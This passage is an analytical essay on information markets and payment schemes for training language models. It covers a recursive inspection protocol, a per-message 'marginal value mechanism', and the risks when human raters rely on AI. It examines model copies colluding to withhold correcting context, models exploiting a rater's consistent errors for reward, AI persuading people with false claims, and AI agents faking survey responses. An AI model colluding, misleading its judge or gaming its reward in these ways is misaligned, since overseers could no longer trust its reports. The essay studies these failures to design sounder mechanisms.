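This comes to 0.311 nats for the bare result and 0.044 nats for the full account (a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms). On either comparison, the seller does better by leaving out the context, and on the second she can charge seven times as much.

| What the seller reveals | Company's new probability | Expected gain, as the agent sees it | Expected gain, knowing both facts |
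|---|---|---|---|
| The result only | 0.4 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| The result and its context | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The last column shows that, in the view of someone who knew about the full records, the company would have paid for a bare result that made its forecast worse than it was at the start.

A more suspicious agent might avoid this mistake. A seller whose trial used short notices would mention them, because that raises the probability to 0.5 and the expected gain to 0.511. An agent that knew the seller had the whole trial report could therefore take her silence about the notices as a sign that the clinic had sent full records, and move its probability only to 0.2. The example depends on the agent not knowing what the seller has left out.

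### Letting the agent ask for advice

Another seller may know about the clinic's records, but she has no reason to mention them when the company asks about families in general. She would have a reason if the agent asked the market whether to buy this particular trial result. Rahaman and colleagues' Information Bazaar doesn't allow that, because its agents ask follow-up questions only about information they have already bought.

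Pallavi Sudhir sketched a market with such questions in an earlier post, *Reinforcement Learning from Market Feedback, and other uses of information markets* (2024). In one of its examples, a shopper's agent considers buying the information that only 5 in 1,000 units of an appliance were faulty. That rate sounds good until another seller offers the fact that the industry average is 1 in 1,000. Someone else might say that the study doesn't exist, and its author might then produce a signature to show it does. At each step, the agent must decide whether to buy a piece of information, and further information could help it decide.

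The simplest way to arrange this is to apply the Bazaar's inspection to itself, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call successive inspection. The company has to choose a rule, so it receives offers of information about rules. The agent has to choose among those offers, so it receives offers of information about them, and so on. The agent makes each choice using only the information it bought for that choice. An endless chain would have no well-defined answer, because each choice would depend on the next. The agent therefore stops at a fixed depth and makes the deepest choice without further information.

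In the paper's counterexample, a person can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. Boiled legumes are the best choice, rice is somewhat worse, and raw legumes are poisonous. Two first-level offers contain the claims that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. A second-level offer contains the claim that boiling removes the toxins. All three offers could even be free.

Under successive inspection, the fact about boiling reaches only the agent that chooses between the two warnings. That agent knows that boiled legumes would be best, but it has no way to tell the person who is about to eat. The best it can do is pass on the warning about legumes, so that she eats rice. The fact bought at the second level was also useful for choosing the meal, but the protocol discards it before she makes that choice.

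Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think successive inspection is good enough if all the sellers know the same things. But a market with outside experts is useful mainly because the experts know different things.

### The Recursive Inspection Protocol

Their own design, the Recursive Inspection Protocol, makes two changes. What the agent buys at one level stays available for every later decision. And the agent chooses each purchase with all of those later decisions in mind. With a depth of two, it works like this:

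1. The company posts its question, and sellers reply with first-level offers.
2. The agent asks which of these offers it should buy, and sellers reply with second-level offers.
3. One copy of a language model reads all the offers from both levels and buys what it wants from the second level. It forgets the other second-level offers.
4. Another copy reads the first-level offers and the second-level purchases, and buys what it wants from the first level. It forgets the other first-level offers.
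5. The company chooses a rule after reading the purchases from both levels and nothing else.

The agent therefore decides on the offers in the reverse order of their arrival. It first decides on the purchase furthest from the company's question, when it can see the most, and it chooses a rule last.

For a general depth N, let d₀ be the company's choice of rule, Oₙ the offers at level n, and dₙ the purchases from among them. The agent then chooses

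dₙ = the d that maximises E[U(d, dₙ₊₁, …, d_N) | O₁, …, Oₙ, dₙ₊₁, …, d_N],

where U is the score of the rule that the company will end up with, less the price of everything the agent has bought at any level. With N = 1, this is a single inspection of the kind used in the Bazaar.

The paper also gives the protocol as a short program that takes a question, collects offers, turns "which of these should I buy?" into a new question, and calls itself on it. The program then answers the original question using everything that came back. The printed version is simplified and has no stopping rule, so a real program would also have to count the levels of recursion so that it can stop.

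### The family's notice at a depth of two

Suppose the company has three possible rules for the assistant: tell a relative at once, keep quiet, or first ask the user whether she is afraid of anyone and then tell someone else. A first-level offer is a review, priced at 6 points, finding that the relative who gets the notice is often the source of the danger. A second-level offer is a study, priced at 4 points, finding that users nearly always name such a relative if the assistant asks. The table shows the score the company would expect from each rule, depending on what it has read.

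| What the company has read | Tell at once | Keep quiet | Ask, then tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| The review | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| The study | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| Both | 10 | 50 | 80 |

With a single inspection, the agent reads the review and sees that the company is about to make a bad mistake. The agent buys the review, the company keeps quiet, and the score is 50 − 6 = 44 points.

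Successive inspection gives the same result. The agent would buy the review whether or not it had read the study, and the study would never reach the company, so the study isn't worth 4 points.

Under the recursive protocol, the first copy of the model reads both documents and buys the study because doing so leads to a higher score. If it does not buy the study, the second copy will buy the review and the company will end up with 44 points. If it does, the second copy will still buy the review, the company will read both and ask first, and the score will be 80 − 6 − 4 = 70.

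With hindsight, the company could have done better still by asking first and buying nothing, which would have scored 80. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore don't claim that the protocol makes the best choices given all the information on offer. The best choice would always be to pick the right rule without buying any of the evidence for it, but the company can't know which rule is right without evidence.

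The protocol also gives rival sellers a reason to supply the context missing from the clinic's result. If the result is cheap and the first copy doesn't buy the fact about full records, the second copy will see only the result and buy it, leaving the company 0.047 nats worse off before prices. If the first copy does buy the fact, the company will gain 0.044 nats. The fact is therefore worth up to 0.092 nats to the company, so a rival seller can earn money by correcting a misleading offer.

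At the deepest level, however, nobody checks the offers. A fact offered as a correction can mislead if it lacks context, and at a depth of two the first copy has to judge it unaided. Greater depth moves this weakness further from the company's question but doesn't remove it. It also means more reading, since with ten offers at each level and a depth of five, the first copy reads fifty texts. The paper suggests that the cost of inspection makes the recursion stop.

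In Pallavi Sudhir's earlier post, sellers bid for the agent's attention. The agent considers only the highest bidder's offer, and only if the bid exceeds the cost of reading it. This pays the agent for reading, but an honest correction could go unread because the seller of a misleading endorsement bid more.

All of this assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly. The models in the previous section's experiments favoured products in certain positions, and recursion relies on such models at every level. If each of two copies buys the right things 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both get it right only 81% of the time.

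### A server without results

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have written infonomy-server, a server for the protocol. They suggest using it for a question-and-answer site, private product inspections, notes that add context to social media posts, and payments for the reasoning behind forecasts in prediction markets. The paper includes screenshots of the server but no experiment with it, so there is no evidence yet of how well the protocol works with real models, sellers or buyers.

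Ecosyste.ms' *infonomy-server*, an indexed copy of the project's own description, describes a server where buyers post decisions. The server sends each decision to the inboxes of sellers whose filters match it, and sellers reply with offers that have public fields and a private text. Human sellers can reply in their own time, while automated sellers either send a fixed text or call a language model. If the buyer asks for an inspection, a language model reads the private texts, posts further questions if it needs to, and decides what to buy.

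A seller has to read an offer to advise on it, so Arrow's problem recurs at the next level. The server therefore shows the further questions only to automated sellers, the seller who made the original offer, and buyers who have already paid for the text. A human expert who knows about the clinic's records would see nothing unless she had bought the result or ran an automated seller, so the people best placed to correct a misleading offer may never hear of it.

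The same description lists work the developers had not finished, including automated tests, payments, verified information, and finding the first buyers and sellers. They may have done some of it since. Another item would hide any purchased advice about an offer that the model went on to reject. This makes sense as protection for sellers, because a detailed rebuttal can give away most of the text it rebuts. But it would depart from the published protocol, in which the final decision can draw on everything the agent bought.

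### Is it better than every alternative?

The paper's main theorem about the recursive protocol is that a company that doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect at least as high a score from it, after subtracting prices, as from any "admissible purchase protocol". An admissible protocol has the same decisions to make, in the same order, and can make them by any method, except that no decision may depend on deeper offers that the agent didn't buy. For example, the company could always buy the cheapest offer, or never buy anything.

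The proof takes any rival protocol and replaces its decisions one at a time, starting with the company's choice of a rule and working back to the deepest purchase. Each replacement is the best choice given the information available at that point, so it should never lower the expected score. The last replacement turns the rival into the recursive protocol, which must therefore be at least as good as the original rival.

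An example that is not in the paper shows that the argument needs a further condition. Suppose a state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the company earns 1 point if it guesses the state correctly. One seller offers a report of the state for 0.6 points, and another offers a worthless text for free. The depth is one, so the agent reads both offers and buys what it wants, and then the company guesses.

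In a rival protocol, the agent takes the worthless text exactly when the report gives the state as 1. The company guesses 1 if it receives the text and 0 if it receives nothing. It is always right and never pays, so it earns 1 point. This protocol is admissible because the guess depends only on what the agent took.

Now suppose that under the recursive protocol the company reads only the contents of what the agent bought. If it receives nothing useful, it has no reason to prefer either guess, so say it guesses 0. The agent knows this, so if the state is 0, it buys nothing and the company earns 1. If the state is 1, the agent must buy the report to prevent a wrong guess, and the company earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

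| Protocol | Score if the state is 0 | Score if the state is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless text as a signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recursive, reading contents only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In this example, the proof breaks at the first replacement, which should never lower the score. That replacement makes the company guess from the contents alone. The company now ignores the worthless text and always guesses 0, so its average score falls from 1 to 0.5. It loses points because it had learned something from the agent's choice that was not in the text. The second replacement lets the agent buy the report when that helps, which raises the average to 0.7.

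The theorem does hold against any rival whose purchases give its later decisions no information beyond the contents of the purchased texts. In this example, such a rival can earn at most 0.5, by never buying the report. This version of the theorem covers most of the simple rules a company might think of, but it is weaker than the one the paper states.

The company could instead draw conclusions from what the agent did and didn't buy. The outcome then depends on how the company interprets a purchase. If it reads the worthless text as a sign that the state is 1, the agent has a reason to send the text when the state is 1, and they earn 1. If it thinks the text means nothing, the agent has no reason to send it, and they earn 0.7. In both cases, neither the agent nor the company could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

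Game theorists study this kind of situation as a game with imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something she once knew. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that such a player can represent a team whose members have trouble communicating. In their example, a footballer picks a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and picks again just before she kicks. She can score only if the two choices match. If we remove their goalkeeper and award 2 points for a shot to the left and 1 for a shot to the right, a player who picks right both times would miss if she changed only one choice, even though picking left both times would earn her twice as much.

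Choosing the best action at each step, given what happens at the other steps, therefore doesn't guarantee the best overall plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that the best overall plan always passes this step-by-step test, but researchers often settle for any plan that passes because the best one is so hard to find.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh model their protocol as a game with imperfect recall. They say in a footnote that the usual difficulties don't matter here, because the agent forgets only offers and not its own actions. The example suggests otherwise, since the agent's actions are all on record and the trouble comes from the forgotten report. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls this kind of forgetting "signal loss" and distinguishes it from cases where a player forgets only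 her own actions.

### What a purchase gives away

The worthless text in the example in effect lets the company steal the report, since the company learns the state and the report's seller earns nothing. With ten free texts, the agent could send any of 1,024 messages by choosing which to take. A platform could prevent deliberate codes by running the same approved agent for every buyer, as the Bazaar does in simulation.

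An honest agent also leaks information. Under the recursive protocol in the example, the agent buys the report only if the state is 1, so a company that receives nothing can infer that the state is 0. Half the time, it therefore gets the report's whole content for free. Pallavi Sudhir's earlier post noted this leak, pointing out that someone is much more likely to buy evidence that Bigfoot is real than evidence that he isn't. Stopping the leak completely would require making purchases independent of the texts' contents, which would make inspection pointless.

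According to the post, the leak should matter less for ideas than for answers, because there are so many more possible ideas. That seems right, since the decision to buy can reveal an entire yes-or-no answer, such as whether notices usually help, but very little of a new way to word the notice. But much of what a company would want to know about its privacy rules is closer to a yes-or-no answer, so sellers might charge more or stay away.

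### Sellers choose what to offer

The theorem averages over the offers the company expects to receive and takes those offers as given. But sellers decide what to offer, and they can adapt to how the company buys. So even with the extra condition, the theorem doesn't show that sellers will be truthful or supply the context of their claims.

For example, the seller of the clinic's result could profit from both the misleading offer and its correction. Suppose she sells the bare result for 0.01 nats and, at the second level, the fact about full records for 0.09. If the agent doesn't buy the correction, the company will buy the bare result and lose 0.057: 0.047 from being misled and 0.01 from the price. If the agent buys it, the company will gain 0.044 from the two facts but pay 0.10 for them, a loss of 0.056. The agent therefore buys the correction, and the company is worse off than if it had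 never consulted the market. A rival who also knew about the records could offer the correction for less, but only if the server lets her see the question.

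## Can recursive payment train an AI to tell people what they need to know?

The seller of the clinic's result could mislead the company because few others knew what she knew. A developer training a language model is in a better position because she can run as many copies of the model as she likes, and they all know the same things. If one copy leaves out the fact that the clinic sent full records, the next copy can mention it, and it will if it is rewarded for correcting the first.

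Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a payment of this kind, which they call the marginal value mechanism. (They consider their purchase protocol unsuitable for training, because a model has to generate each answer at some expense, while the sellers in a market can often look theirs up.) It works like this:

1. The human notes what she would do without any help.
2. One copy of the model sends her a message, and she notes what she would do now.
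3. Another copy reads the conversation and adds a message, and she updates her note. This step repeats until a copy expects to do no better by speaking than by staying silent.
4. Having read everything, the human judges how much each change of plan helped or hurt. The developer pays each copy for the change that its message caused, less the price of the message.

Let aₙ be the human's best action after n messages, U(a) the score of an action, and pₙ the price of message n, which can stand for the effort of producing it. Copy n then receives

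E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | all messages] − pₙ.

The company with three possible rules starts out planning to tell a relative at once. It switches to keeping quiet after one copy supplies the review about dangerous relatives. Another copy then supplies the study about asking users whom they fear, and the company switches to asking first. The table uses the scores the company expects after reading both documents.

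| Message | Change of plan | Improvement, judged at the end | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Tell at once → keep quiet | 50 − 10 = 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Study | Keep quiet → ask first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Both | Tell at once → ask first | 80 − 10 = 70 | 10 | 60 |

The payments always add up to the total improvement less the prices. Each plan in between counts once in favour of the copy that persuaded the human to adopt it, and once against the copy that persuaded her to drop it. Those terms cancel, which leaves

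E[U(a_N) − U(a₀) | all messages] − (p₁ + … + p_N).

### A market settled by the human's final view

If the human's task is to state a probability, and the logarithmic rule scores it, the payment takes a familiar form. Let qₙ be her probability after n messages and r her final probability. Copy n receives

r ln(qₙ/qₙ₋₁) + (1 − r) ln((1 − qₙ)/(1 − qₙ₋₁)) − pₙ.

Apart from the price, this is the market scoring rule from Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market, where a final judgement replaces the outcome. Their participants state probabilities themselves, whereas here a copy can only send a message, and the human's reaction to it changes the probability.

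In the clinic example, the result alone raises the company's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, and adding the context lowers it to 0.2. If the messages are free, the copies earn the following amounts, in nats.

| What the copies do | First copy | Second copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare result, then silence | 0.3112 | 0 | 0.3112 |
| Bare result, then context | −0.0471 | 0.0915 | 0.0444 |
| Result and context together, then silence | 0.0444 | 0 | 0.0444 |

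The second copy earns 0.0915 by supplying the context, which turns the first copy's gain into a loss. A first copy that expects this will give the full account itself and earn 0.0444.

Misleading the human and then correcting her earns the same total as telling her everything at once. But under the method in *AI safety via market making*, a trader that plans ahead can profit by misleading her first and correcting her later.

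### Messages that nobody wants to answer

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a theorem about what the copies will say if each one correctly foresees how later copies will respond. It relies on two definitions. A message extends a conversation if the human, after reading it, thinks the improvement was worth at least its price. A message is inextensible if every reply that extends it can be followed by another extension that makes the conversation inextensible again. They take the idea from debate, where the first speaker looks for an argument that survives every rebuttal.

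According to the theorem, the first copy sends the inextensible message that the human values most when she reads it, and all later copies stay silent. If this is right, a trained model would give her one message that she could act on, and the other copies would matter only because they could have replied.

The definition counts a message as an extension even if it earns exactly zero. Silence earns zero because it changes nothing and costs nothing, so there is always another extension, and the definition never reaches the point where nobody has anything to add. A small change fixes this by requiring an extension to earn more than zero.

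A more serious gap in the proof is that it assumes a reply is unprofitable if another copy can profitably follow it. That makes sense if the later message refutes the reply, but the later message might add to it instead.

The company's two documents show the difference, in an example that is not in the paper. Suppose each copy can send only one document. A copy that sends the review earns 34 points, even after the next copy adds the study. Under the repaired definition, opening with silence is inextensible, because only the review extends silence (the study alone doesn't change the company's plan) and the study can then follow the review. Neither document is inextensible as an opening, because the other can follow it and then there is nothing left to say. The theorem therefore implies that the first copy will stay silent and earn nothing, although it could earn 34 points by sending the review.

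The paper does allow a copy to combine messages at the sum of their prices, although the printed proof doesn't use this at the step in question. If the first copy sends both documents together, it earns 60 points and nobody can add anything, which makes the pair inextensible. Silence can still be extended, so the theorem correctly predicts that the first copy will send both.

Combining messages also closes the gap in general, as long as the number of facts is finite. If a copy expects others to add to what it says, it could say everything they would have said and collect their payments as well as its own. None of those payments is negative, because each copy could have stayed silent and earned zero. The human ends up knowing the same things, so no copy has a reason to add more. A copy therefore never leaves a profitable addition to the next one.

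Working backwards from the point where the human knows everything, one can then show that the next copy stays silent after a message exactly when that message is inextensible. This argument assumes that copies respond only to what the human knows, not to how earlier copies split it into messages, and that they stay silent if speaking would earn them nothing. Under these assumptions, the theorem's three conclusions hold.

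The argument also assumes that the first copy can find the right combination. Chen and Waggoner study a related problem, in which someone with a limited budget chooses what information to acquire before making a decision. If the pieces of information are substitutes, an efficient method can get about 63% of the best achievable value. If they are complements, no method can guarantee any positive share of that value without an exponential number of queries about what different combinations are worth. Pairing one review with one study is easy, but a model that knows thousands of facts about families and notices could miss the few that matter in combination.

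### The cost of defending a true message

Even if every copy reasons perfectly, the mechanism can suppress a true and useful message. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with an example, applied here to the choice between keeping quiet and telling the family. At first, the company expects 1 point from keeping quiet and 0 from telling. A report reverses the two scores, a rebuttal reverses them again, and an answer to the rebuttal reverses them a third time. Given everything the model knows, telling is the better choice. The report and the rebuttal cost almost nothing, but the answer costs 100 points.

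| Messages sent | Copy that sends the report | Copy that sends the rebuttal | Copy that sends the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | +1 | – | – |
| Report and rebuttal | −1 | +1 | – |
| All three | +1 | −1 | 1 − 100 = −99 |

No copy will spend 100 points to earn 1, so none would answer the rebuttal. The first copy expects the rebuttal, so it says nothing. The company keeps quiet, although the report alone would have led it to the better choice. If the first copy sent all three messages at once, it would lose 99 points.

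The result changes if more is at stake. Suppose the better choice is worth 200 points more than the other. A copy that answered the rebuttal would then earn 200 − 100 = 100 points. A copy considering the rebuttal would foresee this and stay silent, so the first copy could safely send the report without anyone having to spend 100 points on an answer.

High prices can also leave misleading messages uncorrected. If the context in the clinic example cost more than 0.0915 nats, no copy would supply it, and the first copy would earn 0.3112 for the bare result. This could easily happen with questions about confidentiality, because one sentence can describe a notice that ended badly, but explaining why that case was unusual may take pages.

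In the example with the rebuttal, the mechanism suppresses the report only if the stakes are no higher than the 100 points needed to defend it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a similar limit for every case. Let K be everything the model knows, x* the message that the first copy sends, and V(x) the improvement that message x brings, less its price. They would like to show that

E[V(x*) | K] ≥ maxₓ E[V(x) | K] − ε,

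where ε is some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. They have not proved this or settled on a definition of ε.

If the copies stay silent, the human's decision can't fall short of the fully informed one by more than the price of everything she hasn't heard. A copy could always tell her everything the model knows that she doesn't, and nobody could add to that, so the copies must be silent because the improvement would not cover the price. But the paper assumes that the price of everything is infinite, so this crude limit rules nothing out. A useful limit would require a much shorter account that leads to the same decision as K and that nobody could profitably overturn. In the example, the report, the rebuttal and the answer make up such an account, at a price of 100 points.

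### Copies that cooperate

The clinic example also shows what copies could gain by colluding. The two copies earn 0.3112 nats between them if the second keeps quiet about the full records, but only 0.0444 if it speaks up. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that any fixed number of copies might collude to get the largest total payment. They would therefore let the conversation go on for as long as necessary, so that another copy could always join and expose the others.

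This should work if each copy cares only about its own payment, because a newcomer earns 0.0915 by supplying the context. But the newcomer is the same model as the others, so if the model has learned to keep quiet when an earlier copy misleads the human, a hundred more copies will also keep quiet.

What the model learns depends largely on how the developer uses the payments in training. If she rewards each message with its own payment, the model should learn that correcting an earlier copy earns more than staying silent. If she rewards every message with the total for the whole conversation, it should learn that staying silent earns more. Even with separate payments, a model that plans ahead and recognises its own copies might cooperate with them. The mechanism therefore seems to need something like the myopia that Hubinger requires of his trader, and also to need each copy to ignore what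 the others earn.

A developer could also give some turns to a separately trained model, which has less reason to cooperate. But the two models would know different things, so neither could include everything the other might add, and the repair to the proof would fail. They might also hold information back, as traders with complementary information do in prediction markets.

The company's two documents create a similar incentive. Suppose one model knows only the study and the other knows only the review. If the first model sends the study at once, it loses 4 points, because the study alone doesn't change the company's plan. If it waits until the other model has sent the review, it earns 26.

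### A human who makes the same mistake every time

The proofs assume that the human updates her beliefs perfectly. In practice, she might remember an alarming trial result and give too little weight to how the clinic ran the trial. Suppose the context lowers her probability from 0.4 to 0.35, when it should lower it to 0.2. The copy that supplies the context then earns 0.0053 nats instead of 0.0915, and the copy that sent the bare result earns 0.2217 instead of losing 0.0471. If supplying the context costs even 0.01 nats, no copy will supply it.

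More messages don't necessarily help, because the same person judges all of them. That person's occasional slips may average out over many training conversations, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake the person makes every time. Srinivasan and colleagues rely on later forecasters with independent information to weaken the effect of a lie, but copies of one model don't have independent information. The copies can bring up new facts, but if the person always undervalues a certain kind of fact, training gives them little reward for mentioning it.

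Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that forecasters who influence the final judgement can gain by making it more certain, since two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. Copies under the marginal value mechanism have a similar incentive as a group. If messages are free, moving the human from 0.1 to 0.4 earns them 0.3112 nats in total, and moving her to 0.9 earns them 1.758. The payment is the same whether good evidence convinced her or she was easy to convince.

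### What a first experiment could test

The marginal value mechanism has a proof and an example of its failure, but there appears to be no published training run or reply to the proof. Gho and colleagues tested models without training them, and the software that Ecosyste.ms describes handles only the sale of information. Pallavi Sudhir's personal website lists "Reinforcement Learning from Recursive Information Market Feedback" as current work but gives no results.

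The idea of using market payments in training is older than the mechanism. In *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, Pallavi Sudhir sketches an approach in which a model sells information to human raters and its profits are used as the reward. Sudhir describes this as a generalised form of debate with proper incentives for the rater.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes another way to share out a reward. Language models bid for the right to add the next step to a chain of reasoning. The winner pays its bid to the model that added the previous step, and later receives the next winner's bid. Human feedback determines only the final reward. The human would not have to judge how much each step helped, because the bids would provide that estimate. A model that added a misleading step might receive a low bid if the next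 model expected to have to correct it. The paper reports no experiment with this design either, and says that precise theoretical results are the most pressing need.

A first experiment on the marginal value mechanism could use cases like the clinic's, in which the developer knows both the misleading fact and the context that corrects it. She could train one model with a separate payment for each message and another with the total payment for the conversation, then compare how often each model's first copy volunteers the context. She could also vary the price of the context to see whether the model stops supplying it near the price the theory predicts.

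## What happens when the participants use AI themselves?

A developer who pays for human judgements may receive an AI's judgements instead. A rater can paste the assistant's reply into a chatbot and pass on its verdict as her own. A panel member can discuss the case with a chatbot until she agrees with its view.

Some of this help is useful. A panel member may not understand what a two-line notice would contain or what a follow-up study measured, and an assistant can explain these things and help her form a more informed preference. AI help can also save money. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite one study in which GPT labelled emotions in text more consistently and reliably than people did, and another in which people labelled faster and more accurately with AI help. The developer wants to keep these benefits without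 losing the human opinions she set out to collect.

### Two raters who copy the same model

In the earlier two-rater example of peer prediction, honest raters each expect to earn 0.775. Suppose instead that both ask the same AI model, which finds such replies acceptable 60% of the time, and repeat its verdict. They now always agree, so each earns 0.91 if the verdict is "acceptable" and 0.7975 if it is "unacceptable". On average, each expects

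0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.7975 = 0.865.

Neither rater gains by going back to her own opinion if she expects the other to repeat the model's verdict. When that verdict is "acceptable", she earns only 0.6975 by answering "unacceptable". When it is "unacceptable", she earns 0.51 by answering "acceptable", instead of 0.7975.

A rater may gain by copying a good enough model even if the other rater is honest. If a model always recognised whether a reply was the kind that 80% of raters accept or the kind that 30% accept, it would predict the other rater's answer better than her own reaction does. Her expected payoff from repeating the model's verdict would be 0.805, so honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. Models may already be good enough to create this incentive. In data where people compared pairs of AI answers, Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels were more closely related to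 a human expert's labels than a second expert's were.

Comparing answers across several replies stops raters from profiting by always saying "acceptable", but it makes copying even more attractive. Copiers always agree with each other about the same reply, and their answers about different replies match 52% of the time, so they expect to earn 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, four times what honest raters earn.

The developer also learns much less than the number of reports suggests. If n reports each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

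σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

which is what she would get from n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent reports. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 reports carry the weight of 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. Adding another million raters would barely change this, because the figure can never exceed 1/0.3.

If each rater copies the model with probability c and otherwise judges independently, the correlation between two raters' reports is c², provided that the model's verdict is about as uncertain as one person's. A correlation of 0.3 means that raters copy about 55% of the time. Even if they copied only 10% of the time, 1,000 reports would give about as much information as 91 independent ones.

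### Paying only for what the model leaves out

Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a payment scheme in which raters earn nothing by copying an AI. The developer also collects verdicts from a reference model, ideally the one she suspects raters of using. She still rewards two raters for giving the same verdict on the same reply and penalises them for giving the same verdict on different replies, but she compares only replies that received the same verdict from the reference model. Raters who copy that model give the same verdict on all of these replies, so their rewards and penalties cancel.

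| What both raters do | Original payment | Comparison across all replies | Comparison within the model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.775 | 0.12 | 0 to 0.12 |
| Copy the reference model | 0.865 | 0.48 | 0 |

Honest raters earn the full 0.12 if the model's verdict is unrelated to the kind of reply. If the model always identifies the kind correctly, they earn nothing, because their remaining differences of opinion are unrelated to one another. The payment therefore rewards only what raters share with each other but not with the model. The rater whose brother was violent gets nothing for an insight that no other rater shares, although the developer may need that insight most.

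The method also depends on the reference model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five language models on human labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. Two people still had more in common than a copier and a person did when the copied answers and the reference answers came from the same model, but this didn't always hold when they came from different models. Even answers from two separate runs of the same model stayed related after the adjustment. This leaves room for a participant to cheat by reading the reply herself and then blending her opinion with the model's, which the method's guarantee against ordinary copying doesn't cover.

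To test whether the method could detect cheating, the researchers replaced some of the human labellers with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or mostly gave the most common answer. When the task was comparing AI answers, the new method ranked a real labeller above a cheater 85% of the time on average, against 70% for a method that made the same kind of comparison without a reference model. For the social media comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. Since the labels already existed, the test shows that the score can pick out copiers, but not that people would stop copying if their pay depended on the score.

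### An assistant that changes the judgement it helps to express

An AI assistant can persuade a rater, so she may end up with its opinion even if she never copies from it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much AI can change people's opinions. It reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

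The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't improve their results significantly. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

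In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when slowed down. False claims were roughly as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. So a panel member who feels that an assistant has taught her a lot about confidentiality may be right, but her feeling isn't good evidence that it has.

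These systems were told to persuade people, unlike an assistant that someone asks to help word an answer. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other studies in which AI changed people's moral stance, and in which ordinary conversations with chatbots shifted their political views. None of this work measures how much an assistant changes a rater's verdict on another assistant's behaviour.

The AI's effect on attitudes fades. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer could ask panel members for a verdict right after they use an assistant and again some months later, and settle bets by the later verdict. The delay would remove much of the persuasion, but perhaps also much of what members had learned, so they would need to reread the facts before voting again.

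She could also keep the panel from using AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested two ways of doing this in a survey about privacy and drones. On the recruitment platform Prolific, where under 10% of participants seemed to use AI without any intervention, they asked 50 people to avoid it and found no sign that any of them used it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where over 80% seemed to use it, they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. These rates are estimates, because Xu and Malkin inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text.

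Members of an unassisted panel also miss what an assistant could help them understand. As a compromise, the developer could record each member's opinion before and after they talk to an assistant. The developer could then see where the assistant had changed someone's mind and check whether the reasons for the change were true.

Another remedy is to assign different assistants to raters at random. If raters who talked to one assistant would tell the brother much more often than raters who talked to another, the assistants must have caused the difference. Using several assistants also makes the reports more independent. With five equally popular assistants whose errors are unrelated, two copiers share an assistant only a fifth of the time, so the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and 1,000 reports carry as much information as 16 independent ones instead of 3.3. The gain would be smaller if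 the assistants had learned the same errors from similar training data.

When raters use different AI assistants, the payment scheme of Zhang, Pang and colleagues is harder to use, because the developer no longer knows which model to compare each rater with. She can avoid this by supplying the assistants herself and recording their responses, although raters could still open a different chatbot in another window. There seems to be no published test of assigning raters different assistants in an information market.

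### Participants who are not people

Someone who wants many votes or many small payments can run AI agents that fill in the forms on their own. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an artificial respondent that keeps a consistent life story and types like a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, and he showed that someone could instruct it to distort a poll.

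AI agents that answer surveys may still be rare. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their tests for such agents to 211 people who took the survey in person, to measure how often humans fail. Only 2.4% did. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, but some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

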